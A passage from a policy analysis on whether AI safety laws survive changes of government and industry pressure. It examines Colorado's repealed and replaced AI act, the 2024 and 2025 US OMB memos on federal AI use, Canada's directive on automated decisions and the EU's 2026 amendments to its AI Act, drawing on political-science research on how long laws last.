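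By then the law's main benefits, including an expansion of Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, had been available for more than three years. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that Medicaid "helped save" the law because millions of people depended on it and governors, hospitals and insurers had a stake in it too. Hospitals had already pressured several Republican governors into accepting the expansion in their states after they at first refused it, as Patashnik and Zelizer describe.

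The attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act may itself have made the law more popular. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu argue in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* that a credible threat to a policy draws attention to it and makes even strong partisans think about what they could lose. But new laws do not always reshape politics, and Jacobs and Mettler argue in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* that other political forces can offset their effects. Repeal also nearly passed. If one of the three Republicans who voted against it had switched sides, the vice-president could have broken the tie in its favour.

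Congress ended some parts of the Affordable Care Act, including the tax penalty for going without insurance, a tax on expensive employer health plans and a board meant to limit Medicare spending. According to Patashnik, the economists who helped design the law had considered measures like the last two among the most important for controlling costs. Few people could point to anything these measures had done for them. AI safety rules have more in common with these measures than with Medicaid.

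Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act overwhelmingly in 1988 and repealed it by large margins about a year later. The act would have added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. President Reagan agreed to it on condition that older people paid for it themselves. Congress raised a general premium to cover a third of the cost and charged better-off pensioners for the rest. The richest would pay an extra $800, which was less than their new benefits were worth. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay $800, and support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain the most.

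The charges began in 1989, but the main drug benefit was not due until 1991, so nobody could answer the false claims by pointing to someone whose medicines the act had paid for.

### Why supporters often fail to appear

Some laws offer each person or place too little to be worth defending. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate help on about a dozen poor cities. Its backers made it available in 227 congressional districts to win votes, but did not increase the total funding. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, no group cared much about keeping such small amounts, and the government merged the programme into another a few years later.

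Other benefits arrive too late to build support for a law. The government began collecting the Social Security payroll tax in 1937 but did not plan to pay regular pensions until 1942. A rival programme of aid for poor older people was paying out immediately and becoming more popular. In 1939 Congress brought the first pensions forward to 1940, made them more generous and covered workers' surviving dependants. Social Security therefore gained support in large part because legislators noticed that the original law wasn't building it and amended the law.

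Divisive votes can also weaken a law. If companies expect the next government to repeal it, they have less reason to reorganise around it, and the law lacks the investments that would have made repeal costly. Galvin and Thurston likewise warn in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that policies do not automatically create the conditions for their own survival.

Among Patashnik and Zelizer's cases, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is the closest parallel to an AI safety law. Congress passed it to prevent another financial crash, a huge benefit but one that voters cannot see. Banks could see what the act cost them, and 488 companies and other groups reported lobbying on it in the first quarter of 2011 alone. The act left much of its detail to agencies, which had missed 61 percent of the 280 rule-making deadlines that had passed by September 2013. Spending heavily on compliance did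 not make banks loyal supporters of the act. They seemed to want a weaker version, with enough government oversight to give them political cover.

### Who might defend an AI safety rule

An AI safety rule works by preventing accidents, and nobody can know that they would have been the victim of an accident that never happened. Patashnik likewise argues that public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of a disease may do a great deal of good but are hard to build a coalition around. The people a rule protects are therefore unlikely to organise in its defence. Its supporters are more likely to be people who earn money from it or can use it themselves.

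Auditors could become supporters of AI safety laws. Patashnik and Zelizer note that laws with widely spread benefits can build support when they provide income for companies that deliver a service. Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier developers from 2028. In 2026, California passed a law to certify independent organisations that check AI companies' safety claims, the first of its kind in any state, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Both laws should create businesses that would lose income if the laws were repealed. However, there is no evidence yet that auditors have defended an AI law, and they might defend the requirement to hire them while preferring that the audits stay easy to pass.

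The evidence that insurers support AI safety laws is mixed at best. An insurer that sells cover against AI accidents would benefit from rules that make accidents rarer and easier to price. But insurers also use AI to set premiums and assess claims, so safety laws regulate them too. Colorado's new law gave them special treatment, which is more consistent with wanting protection from AI rules than with wanting to defend them.

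There is better evidence that companies support rules they already follow. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois audit law. But these were new bills, and it is not yet known whether either company would spend money to stop a repeal. Dodd-Frank suggests that even companies that have paid to comply with a law may prefer a weaker one.

People with a right to contest AI decisions could be a law's most useful supporters, because the right makes the law visible to them. Rejected rental applicants have a reason to care about the law if a letter tells them that software contributed to the decision and that they can ask for a person to review it. But they don't know one another, and most will stop thinking about the matter once they find a flat. Veterans and pensioners were much easier to organise because they had a shared identity. Colorado's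 new law gives people this kind of right from January 2027, so there is no evidence yet about its political effects.

### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, in May 2024 despite reservations. It covered "high-risk" systems that businesses used in major decisions about people, such as whether to hire, lend to or insure them. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), the businesses would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. These duties were to take effect on 1 February 2026.

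Industry strongly opposed the law, and some Democrats had doubts. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session and again in a special session that August, though in the special session they moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado in federal court. President Trump had told the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and it intervened in the case. On 27 April the court temporarily blocked enforcement of the state's AI act while the case continued (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

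SB 26-189, the bill to replace Colorado's 2024 AI act, was before legislators on 1 May and passed on 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that it had broad support from both parties. Its lead sponsor in the state Senate, Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 act.

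Pressure to weaken the act began long before xAI's lawsuit. Legislators had been trying to revise it for two years, a state working group had recommended changes, and the June start date was approaching anyway. The lawsuit probably made agreement more urgent, as legislators took up the repeal bill just days after the court order.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI systems | Technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a major decision |
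| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
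| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation (until 2030) |
| Original start date | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Source | Senate Bill 24-205; LawFuel | Colorado General Assembly |

The 2024 act fails every part of the survival test. Its text is no longer law, its duties never took effect, nothing replaced its main duty, and nobody enforced it.

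The 2026 act has done better so far. Its duties are as strong as when it passed, although most of the act has not yet taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that xAI's case could delay those duties. According to Mills, the case was still open in October, while the attorney general prepared for a public hearing on detailed rules.

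Colorado's law seems to have few resources for enforcement. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, provides $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the attorney general's department will need an extra 0.4 of a full-time position. That is two days of work a week for a law that covers employers, landlords and lenders across the state. Existing staff can help, but they have other consumer laws to enforce.

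### Retreat or refinement

Scace describes the new law as scaled back, because the old one required companies to prevent discrimination and the new one mostly requires them to inform people. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the opposite view, based on an analysis by the law firm Mintz. In this view, Colorado has shifted its focus from the technology to its effects on people. The new law covers more kinds of software, and a company cannot escape it just by having a person approve the software's recommendation.

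Parts of the text support Mintz's view. The law no longer depends on whether a system counts as "high-risk" AI, so it can cover simpler scoring software. Its definition of human review requires a trained reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision, looks at the underlying evidence, and does not simply accept the software's output. Another clause stops developers and their customers from using contracts to shift liability for their own discrimination onto each other. Holland & Knight (2026) describes this clause as new and says businesses need to act on it immediately.

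Mintz is less convincing in claiming that the new test for influence is broader. Under the 2024 act, an AI system's output only had to assist in a decision and be capable of changing the outcome. Under the 2026 act, the output must actually affect the outcome and be more than a minimal factor. The new law also excludes nine categories of activity, including advertising and fraud prevention, from its definition of a major decision.

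Several industries got their own exceptions. Insurers covered by a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying when they sell and price insurance. Most of the law does not apply to medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration, or to health providers and insurers covered by federal health privacy law, except when those providers and insurers make employment decisions. Lenders can rely on the notices federal law already requires if those notices contain the same information. Holland & Knight notes that such provisions were missing or underdeveloped in the 2024 act. Some of these exceptions avoid pointless duplication, and they also fit Vogel's account of broad regulation.

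The text of the new law supports the view that legislators retreated from the 2024 act's main purpose. Nobody now has to check a system for bias before using it on the public, and the person harmed has to notice the problem and ask for a review. The new rights are mostly a reworking of existing ones, because the 2024 act already offered people reasons, correction and an appeal. The changes to the definitions and liability clauses can fairly be called refinements, but they do not replace the duties that legislators removed.

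### The danger of a long gap

Almost as soon as a law passes, companies hire lawyers, check their software and worry about fines. The people the law is meant to help get nothing until its duties apply. Companies therefore bear costs before supporters have any benefits to defend, which gives an advantage to anyone who wants to weaken the law during that time.

A longer gap between a law's passage and its start date also gives opponents more attempts to weaken it. Suppose they have a one in four chance of succeeding in each legislative session, independent of the other sessions. A law that applies after one session has a 75 percent chance of starting intact, while a law that waits through three has only a 42 percent chance. Colorado's 2024 act faced three sessions, the regular ones in 2025 and 2026 and a special one in August 2025. Each postponement can make the next one easier, because companies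 that have not yet spent money on compliance have a stronger reason to ask for more time. The EU has also postponed its AI Act's high-risk duties before they applied.

The risk of a delay between a law's passage and its taking effect depends on who holds power in the meantime. The main benefits of the Affordable Care Act did not begin until almost four years after it passed, and Republicans won the House during that time. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that the delay held back public support. But President Obama could veto a repeal, and he stayed in office until people were using the benefits. Colorado's act lacked this protection even though Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office throughout, because the party had lost confidence in its own law.

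Some delay is justified. Companies need time to change their systems, and an agency may have to explain what terms such as "high-risk" mean before it can fairly punish anyone. The delay can also give legislators a chance to correct mistakes before they do damage.

Legislators can phase in a law's requirements so that people have some experience of it before opponents try to change it. The Affordable Care Act let young adults stay on their parents' insurance long before its larger benefits began. An AI law could similarly start with notices to the public and reports of serious incidents, then add audits and risk assessments later. But the early duties might be so mild that few people notice them, which would leave the harder duties no better protected.

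Colorado's second attempt is scheduled to take effect less than eight months after it was signed, compared with more than twenty months for the first. The legislature's regular sessions run from January to May, so none falls within that period. Unless the court delays the law, its duties will begin just before legislators return in January 2027. This timing removes the easiest opportunity to postpone the law again, though a few days of notices will not create many supporters.

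Starting in January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on how many cases the state has brought and how often companies failed to fix violations in time. The reports do not have to include how many people asked for a human review or how many decisions changed as a result. Those numbers would be the best early sign of whether Coloradans have started to use the law enough to defend it.

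## What changes of government have undone

Colorado's Democrats replaced an AI law they had passed themselves. Rules are harder to keep in place when power moves to people who never wanted them. Political scientists have measured how often American programmes and laws survive intact. The White House has also changed parties twice since 2020, which provides limited evidence about which AI duties a new president keeps.

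### How long federal programmes last

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracks every domestic programme that the US federal government established between 1971 and 2003. Scholars had mostly treated such programmes as impossible to end. The paper's dataset separates ending a programme from restructuring it, so a programme that continues in altered form does not count as ended. Model Cities, which the government merged into another programme, would presumably count as restructured.

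The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* covers 2,059 programmes. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing form. The chance of ending outright was about 1 percent a year.

Statisticians call this kind of figure a hazard rate. Here it is the chance that Congress ends or changes a law during a year, if the law was intact when the year began. If the rate stays at 4.5 percent, 95.5 percent of laws get through the first year, 95.5 percent of those get through the second, and about 63 percent (0.955¹⁰) are untouched after ten years. If Congress ends 1 percent of the remaining laws each year, about 90 percent still exist in some form by then. Supporters of a new law therefore have more reason to worry about revision than repeal.

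Programmes were in more danger when Congress changed hands. Terminations jumped in 1981, President Reagan's first year, as Republicans gained 35 House seats and took control of the Senate, and cuts jumped again under the new Republican majority of the 1990s. The partisan gap between the Congress that created a programme and the one that inherited it strongly influenced whether the programme lasted. Spending also falls by around 4 percent when the old majority loses 10 percent of its seats, according to the university's account, though the paper's figure is for slower growth.

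Ordinary years can do more damage to laws over a decade than a change of party does. In an invented example, the hazard rate is 4.5 percent a year but doubles to 9 percent for the two years after a change of party. After ten years, 57 percent of laws would be untouched, compared with 63 percent if the rate had stayed at 4.5 percent throughout.

Programmes that have lasted about ten years are much less likely to be ended or changed. The university's account attributes this to the interest groups and officials that have built up around them, the policy feedback that Pierson and Patashnik describe. But the average hazard rate would fall even if age gave programmes no protection, because fragile programmes tend to go first. Suppose half of all programmes are fragile, with an annual hazard rate of 8 percent, and half are sturdy, with a rate of 1 percent. The average starts at 4.5 percent. After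 ten years, more than half the fragile programmes have ended or changed, and the average among the remaining programmes is about 3.3 percent, though each programme's own risk is the same as before. The falling rate is therefore consistent with feedback but doesn't prove it.

The university published its account soon after Republicans won the House in 2010, and it named programmes from President Obama's first two years as the most likely to be ended. One of them, the Affordable Care Act, survived with some parts removed. If Congress passed an AI law in 2027, it would go through three presidential elections in the decade when it was most at risk.

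### Whether compromise makes a law last

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found something close to the opposite of the common-sense expectation that a law lasts longer when both parties support it. That expectation seems natural because whoever wins the next election already has a share in such a law, and Patashnik and Zelizer's warning about divisive votes also supports it.

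In one study of significant laws, later Congresses were more likely to amend those passed under divided government, when no single party holds the presidency and both chambers. Amendment was also more likely if the House and Senate were further apart ideologically when the law passed. Strong, unified coalitions wrote the most durable laws because they could protect the policy they wanted from change. Later political conditions, court rulings and features of the law itself also affected the odds of amendment.

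The two views may conflict less than they seem to. A compromise often leaves each side with something it means to fix later, so Congress may amend the law several times without anyone trying to repeal it. A party-line law can be internally consistent and still become a target as soon as the other party wins. Maltzman and Shipan also count an amendment that strengthens a law as a change, so "less durable" in their sense doesn't always mean weaker. Like Berry and colleagues, they measured conditions in Congress and the White House rather than comparing laws that passed with and without bipartisan votes.

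Colorado's reversal shows the risk of relying on political unity to protect a law. A federal frontier-model law normally can't rely on unity anyway, because it will need votes from both parties to reach 60 in the Senate. Maltzman and Shipan's results suggest that Congress would amend such a law sooner than usual if it were passed by the kind of diverse coalition they studied. Its supporters might welcome that if the first version is weak.

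These studies are an imperfect guide to safety rules for other reasons too. A spending programme has recipients who will notice if the money stops. A safety rule usually has no such recipients, so its hazard rate could easily be higher than 4.5 percent. But a programme needs money every year, which gives its opponents a regular chance to cut it, while a duty to publish a safety framework remains law until someone acts to remove it. Counting restructured programmes or amended laws also misses rules that fail without any change to their text. The invented Fair Screening Act, for example, would still have been law after losing all twenty of its inspectors.

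### Rules a president can cancel alone

Congress has so many veto points that a statute can survive because its opponents lack the votes to repeal it. Executive rules don't have this protection, so the ones that survive a handover are better evidence of what the new government wanted, or at least could tolerate. Executive rules on AI in the United States have now been through two handovers, from Trump to Biden in 2021 and from Biden to Trump in 2025.

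Trump signed the oldest of the rules, *Executive Order 13960* (White House, 2020), seven weeks before the end of his first term. It set nine principles for civilian agencies' use of AI, among them that AI should be reliable, understandable and regularly monitored. It also required each agency to publish a yearly list of its non-classified, non-sensitive uses of AI. If an agency found that a system did not comply with the order, it had to plan how to fix or retire it. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were exempt, and the order created no right to sue.

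President Biden kept this order, though he could have cancelled it. His officials put it into practice, and agencies began publishing inventories in June 2022, according to Digital Government Hub's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. The public lists would have been due by about the end of November 2021 if the council designing the format had met its own deadline. By 2024 the combined inventory listed more than 2,000 uses, from spotting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. Trump left the order in place when he returned, so it has outlasted two changes of party.

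Biden's own order lasted a much shorter time. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also known as Executive Order 14110, covered both the government's AI and some private-sector AI. It required companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows but does not require a president to demand such information. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, ending the reporting requirement.

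Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that revoking the order did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it. The AI Safety Institute, for example, continued under a new name and mission. The rules for agencies' own AI stayed in force for another ten weeks because they were in a separate memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which manages the executive branch for the president.

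### The 2024 and 2025 memoranda, duty by duty

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any such system that did not meet them by 1 December 2024, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. On 3 April 2025 Trump's OMB replaced this memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025). The new memo merges "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one "high-impact" category, which covers nearly the same systems.

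| Duty | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a yearly inventory of AI uses | Yes, with details of risks | Yes, with the contents left to later instructions |
| Test before use and assess the impact | Yes | Yes, in less detail |
| Have someone independent of the developers review it | Yes | Yes |
| Keep human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review and appeal | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
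| Tell people that a service uses AI | Yes | No, except in pilots, when possible |
| Tell people when AI led to a decision against them | Yes | No |
| Let people opt out in favour of a human | Where practicable, with exceptions | No, except in pilots, when possible |
| Look for worse results for some groups | Yes, and reduce harmful bias even if it is lawful | Only monitoring for harms such as breaches of civil rights law |
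| Stop using AI that doesn't comply | From December 2024 | From April 2026 |
| Source | OMB | OMB |

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the two memos closely and were struck by how much Trump's OMB had kept. The definition of AI is the same, agencies still need a chief AI officer, and they must still switch off systems that fall short. The new memo is about a third shorter, so it is hard to tell whether some cuts were meant to weaken requirements or just to save words. For instance, it no longer requires agencies to show that AI suits a task better than the alternatives, although they must still compare its expected benefits with their existing processes.

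Other cuts look deliberate. The words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear in the text. The 2024 memo directed agencies to reduce harmful disparities whether or not they were illegal, while its replacement calls for "appropriate mitigations" and covers discrimination only where it is already illegal. Trump also narrowed what the administration considers illegal by rejecting the doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone. That doctrine matters a lot for software, which can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

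Friedler worked on the 2024 memo in the Biden White House, so she has a reason to see its influence in what followed. But Brookings also found the continuity more striking than the change. Brookings gave the new memo too much credit when it presented public disclosure of waivers as an addition, because the 2024 memo had already told agencies to publish a summary of each waiver.

Neither account gives much weight to the dates, which look worse than the wording. The safeguards that Trump's OMB kept had come into force in December 2024, but the replacement gave agencies until April 2026 to comply. That sixteen-month delay means those duties fail the second part of the survival test, even where their wording barely changed. The notice and opt-out duties had applied for only four months when OMB removed them, and for less or not at all where an agency had an extension, so hardly anyone could have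 come to rely on them.

### Why some duties stayed and others went

Two statutes help explain why Trump's OMB issued replacement guidance. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to write guidance on agencies' use of AI. OMB still hadn't done so by 2022, so Congress repeated the requirement in the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which passed as part of the annual defence authorisation law. This act also made the inventories mandatory and told OMB to take the 2020 order's principles into account. Both acts remained in force after Trump revoked Biden's order, so his OMB could rewrite the guidance but could not go without it.

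Statutory backing explains less about whether individual duties lasted. The inventories survived the first change of party, to Biden, almost two years before Congress wrote them into law. Legislation did not make OMB prompt either, since OMB's first memo appeared more than three years after the 2020 act. That act's general instruction that guidance deal with bias kept civil rights in both memos, but left OMB free to cut what agencies had to do about them. A statute that names a specific duty, as the 2022 act does with inventories, leaves a new government much less room to cut it.

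Which party created a duty also matters less than one might expect. Trump had obvious reasons to keep the order he had signed in 2020, but Biden kept it too, without those reasons. Most of what Trump's OMB kept in 2025, including the chief AI officers and the independent reviews, had taken shape under Biden, though some of it had roots in the 2020 order. That order called for regular testing, clear human responsibility and a way to deactivate AI that performed badly. It also called for openness towards Congress and the public, but it didn't require agencies to tell individuals that AI had helped decide their cases. Republicans could therefore see many of the surviving duties as an expanded version of their own policy.

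Appeals don't fit that account. The requirements for notice, appeal and opt-out all drew on the Biden administration's 2022 white paper, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Biden's 2023 order then asked OMB to require notice and human remedies. Notice and appeal therefore had the same partisan origin, and the order behind both had been revoked by April 2025, yet Trump's OMB kept the appeal requirement when it removed the one for notice.

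Cost seems to account for part of the difference. Many agencies already let people appeal a refused benefit, and both memos allow them to extend those procedures to AI. An opt-out is much more expensive because the agency has to keep staff who can do the work without the software. But cost alone doesn't seem to explain why OMB dropped notice, which costs almost nothing to add to a letter, and kept testing, which takes skilled people and time. Notice may have an indirect cost, because people who learn that software contributed to a decision are more likely to challenge it, and the agency has to answer every challenge.

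The explanation that best fits the record is that the new government kept the duties that were useful to it. In announcing the 2025 memos, the White House (2025) quoted an official who blamed bureaucracy for agencies' slow adoption of AI and promised both efficient spending and more public trust. An inventory helps with those aims because it shows which agencies have bought the same tool and could share it. Testing lets an agency find out whether its software works before a failure becomes public. Notice and opt-out mainly help the person affected by a decision. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a similar pattern in North Carolina, where the duties that show the state what AI it runs are in effect, but AI-specific ways to challenge and correct a decision are still only advisory.

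Explaining a duty's survival by its usefulness risks circularity, because it is easy to call a duty useful once a government has kept it. A fairer test would sort the duties beforehand by whether they mainly benefit officials or outsiders. Inventories, testing, monitoring and independent review mainly benefit officials, and all four survived. Of the three that mainly benefit outsiders (notice, opt-out and appeal), only appeal did. The pattern fits well, and low cost can explain the one exception. However, two explanations applied to seven duties in a single change of government will fit almost any result, so this is a hypothesis to test at the next one.

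Friedler and Selbst offer a further reason, which is more organisational than political. An agency can't act on a principle such as "accountable" until someone spells out what the agency must do, and OMB can't write separate instructions for 2,000 uses. Every government that wants its agencies to use AI consistently will therefore need a document of roughly this kind. They also mention two simpler reasons: redoing the memo from scratch would have taken a lot of work, including public consultation, and some of the same people were still around. Lynne Parker, a senior White House science official who promoted the 2025 memos, had worked on AI policy in Trump's first administration and in Biden's. Agencies had also put effort into AI, with at least 57 appointing chief AI officers by July 2024, and Brookings argues that continuity kept that effort worthwhile.

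Almost all of this evidence concerns a government regulating itself. The officials who wrote the duties could see their purpose, and companies had less to gain from fighting them than from fighting rules on their own models. Biden's order also required private developers to report to the government, which is closer to what a frontier safety law would do. That requirement ended on the first day of the next administration, even though the reports would have been useful to any government worried about dangerous models. It might have survived if Congress had required the reports instead of allowing a president to ask for them.

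### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada has had an executive rule of this kind since 2019, when the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees how the government runs itself, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A department that wants to automate a decision fills in a questionnaire about the stakes, the people affected, what the system does and how easily the department could reverse a mistake. The answers produce a risk score, which places the system in one of four levels, as Friedler and Selbst describe. Higher levels bring stricter requirements in areas such as outside review, notice, explanation and human involvement.

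The level also determines who must approve the system. A senior official in charge of the programme can approve levels one and two, the head of the department must approve level three, and only the Treasury Board can approve level four. Friedler and Selbst regard this sign-off as the only solid barrier to using a system. Departments can lower their score by describing safeguards they have adopted, which lets them trade one protection against another. The American memos instead set a minimum that every high-impact system must meet unless a chief AI officer waives it. But Canada's method is simple to follow, which may make departments more willing to comply. Departments must also publish their completed self-assessments.

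Canada's directive was still operating when Friedler and Selbst wrote in 2025, after the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had failed. It still required notice, a duty that Trump's OMB removed in the United States that same year. This suggests that a government can comply with a notice requirement if it wants to, and that the American one failed for some reason other than being unworkable.

But unlike the American rules, the directive has not been tested by a change of governing party. The Liberals were in office when the Treasury Board issued it and have governed Canada ever since, so the change of prime minister in 2025 gave nobody a partisan reason to cancel it. Its six years under one party suggest that the people who run it find it tolerable, but they are weaker evidence that it would survive their opponents. A hostile successor might not need to repeal it, because changing how many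 points each answer is worth would move systems into lower levels, and few people outside the government would notice.

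## Framework statutes in the EU and South Korea

Changing a statute takes a vote of the legislature, so the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act should be better protected than an executive rule like Canada's directive. But legislators have amended both laws, each before some of its main duties had begun.

### How one law covers many uses

A company that sells applicant-ranking software in the EU first checks whether the software meets the AI Act's broad definition of an AI system. It then checks the list of banned practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Next it checks whether the software is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its use is on a separate list, which includes hiring, credit scoring and exam marking.

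The EU AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, so a company that develops an AI hiring tool has to manage risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough, so the company has to wait for standards and guidelines that do. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, with duties that depend on what a model can do.

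This design lets legislators cover hundreds of uses with one vote. It also makes repeal hard, because the Commission would have to propose the repeal, and both Parliament and a large majority of national governments in the Council would have to agree.

The drawback of a framework statute is that a single amending law can change every duty at once. Suppose a country could regulate ten uses of AI with ten separate laws or one framework statute, and legislators have a 5 percent chance each year of gutting any given law. After ten years, each law has about a 60 percent chance of being intact, so on average six uses are still regulated either way. But the chance that none of the ten is still regulated is 40 percent with one statute and about one in 10,000 with separate laws, if each law's survival is independent of the others'. The chance that all ten are still regulated is 60 percent with one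 statute and less than 1 percent with separate laws.

Real amendments are more selective than this, and a broad law probably faces a higher annual risk because it has more opponents. Leaving the details until later also gives those opponents a good argument for delay.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June, according to the official text of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the second date, but the European Parliament's research briefing dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin.

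Those duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring software, sixteen months later than planned. For high-risk systems inside regulated products, they will begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed tying the start to when the missing technical standards became available, with these dates as the latest possible. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

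The delay also exempts more products from the high-risk duties. These duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays much the same will therefore never have to comply, and its maker can keep selling copies. Under the old timetable, only tools on sale before August 2026 would have been exempt. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns.

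Some duties also became weaker:

- Since February 2025 companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level.
- Software used only for convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. A program that shortens the wait for a lift would normally fall outside the high-risk class.
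- The Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.
- Mid-sized companies can file simpler documentation and face lower maximum fines.

The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where other product laws give enough protection to replace parts of the AI Act. The regulation forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, but deciding what counts as equivalent will give industries another chance to ask for exceptions. Parliament or the Council can block the decision by objecting, but neither has to vote to approve it.

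Legislators made other parts of the Act stricter. They banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools made for this purpose and tools whose makers could foresee such output but did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

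Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on nudification apps to the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that users of the social network X had used to make nude images of real people. The outcry came early in 2026, and the ban applied from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). This is very fast for EU law. Legislators already had a list of banned practices, a scale of fines and an amending bill in progress, so they could add the new ban to the list.

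The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, also gained powers. It now supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the general-purpose model they run on, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties. The regulation provides for "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

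According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the regulation did not suspend the bans or the duties for general-purpose models that already applied. Most transparency duties also started on time in August 2026, although generative AI systems already on the market had until December to mark their output as artificial.

In the survival test, the parts of the Act do very differently:

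| Part of the AI Act | Text in force? | Applies on the date first set? | As strong as when passed? | Funded enforcement? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | Yes | Yes, February 2025 | Yes | Incomplete; some national authorities late | European Union |
| General-purpose models | Yes | Yes, August 2025 | Yes | AI Office, since August 2026 | Steptoe; European Parliament |
| Transparency | Yes | Mostly, August 2026 | Yes | Incomplete; some national authorities late | Steptoe; European Union |
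| Staff understanding of AI | Yes | Yes, February 2025 | No | Incomplete; some national authorities late | European Union |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Yes | No, 16 months late | Mostly | Too early to judge | European Union |
| High-risk systems in products | Yes | No, 12 months late | Weaker for some products | Too early to judge | European Union |
| New ban on sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes, December 2026 | Yes | Disputed in three countries | European Commission |

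The dispute in the last row concerns Belgium, Austria and Croatia. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns in November that these countries still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

Legislators left nearly all the duties that already applied in July 2026 intact, but postponed the high-risk duties, the largest group that did not yet apply. This fits the argument that a law is most vulnerable before it applies. But the Act's drafters had given the high-risk duties the latest start dates because they needed the most preparation, so those duties might have been postponed under any timetable. The duty to train staff is a counterexample, since legislators weakened it after it had applied for almost eighteen months.

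### Whether the EU retreated

The public policy researcher Philip Haynes reports in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that some civil society groups saw the amendment as a retreat from hard-won consumer and human rights. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks it changed too little. In her view, the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gave itself more time.

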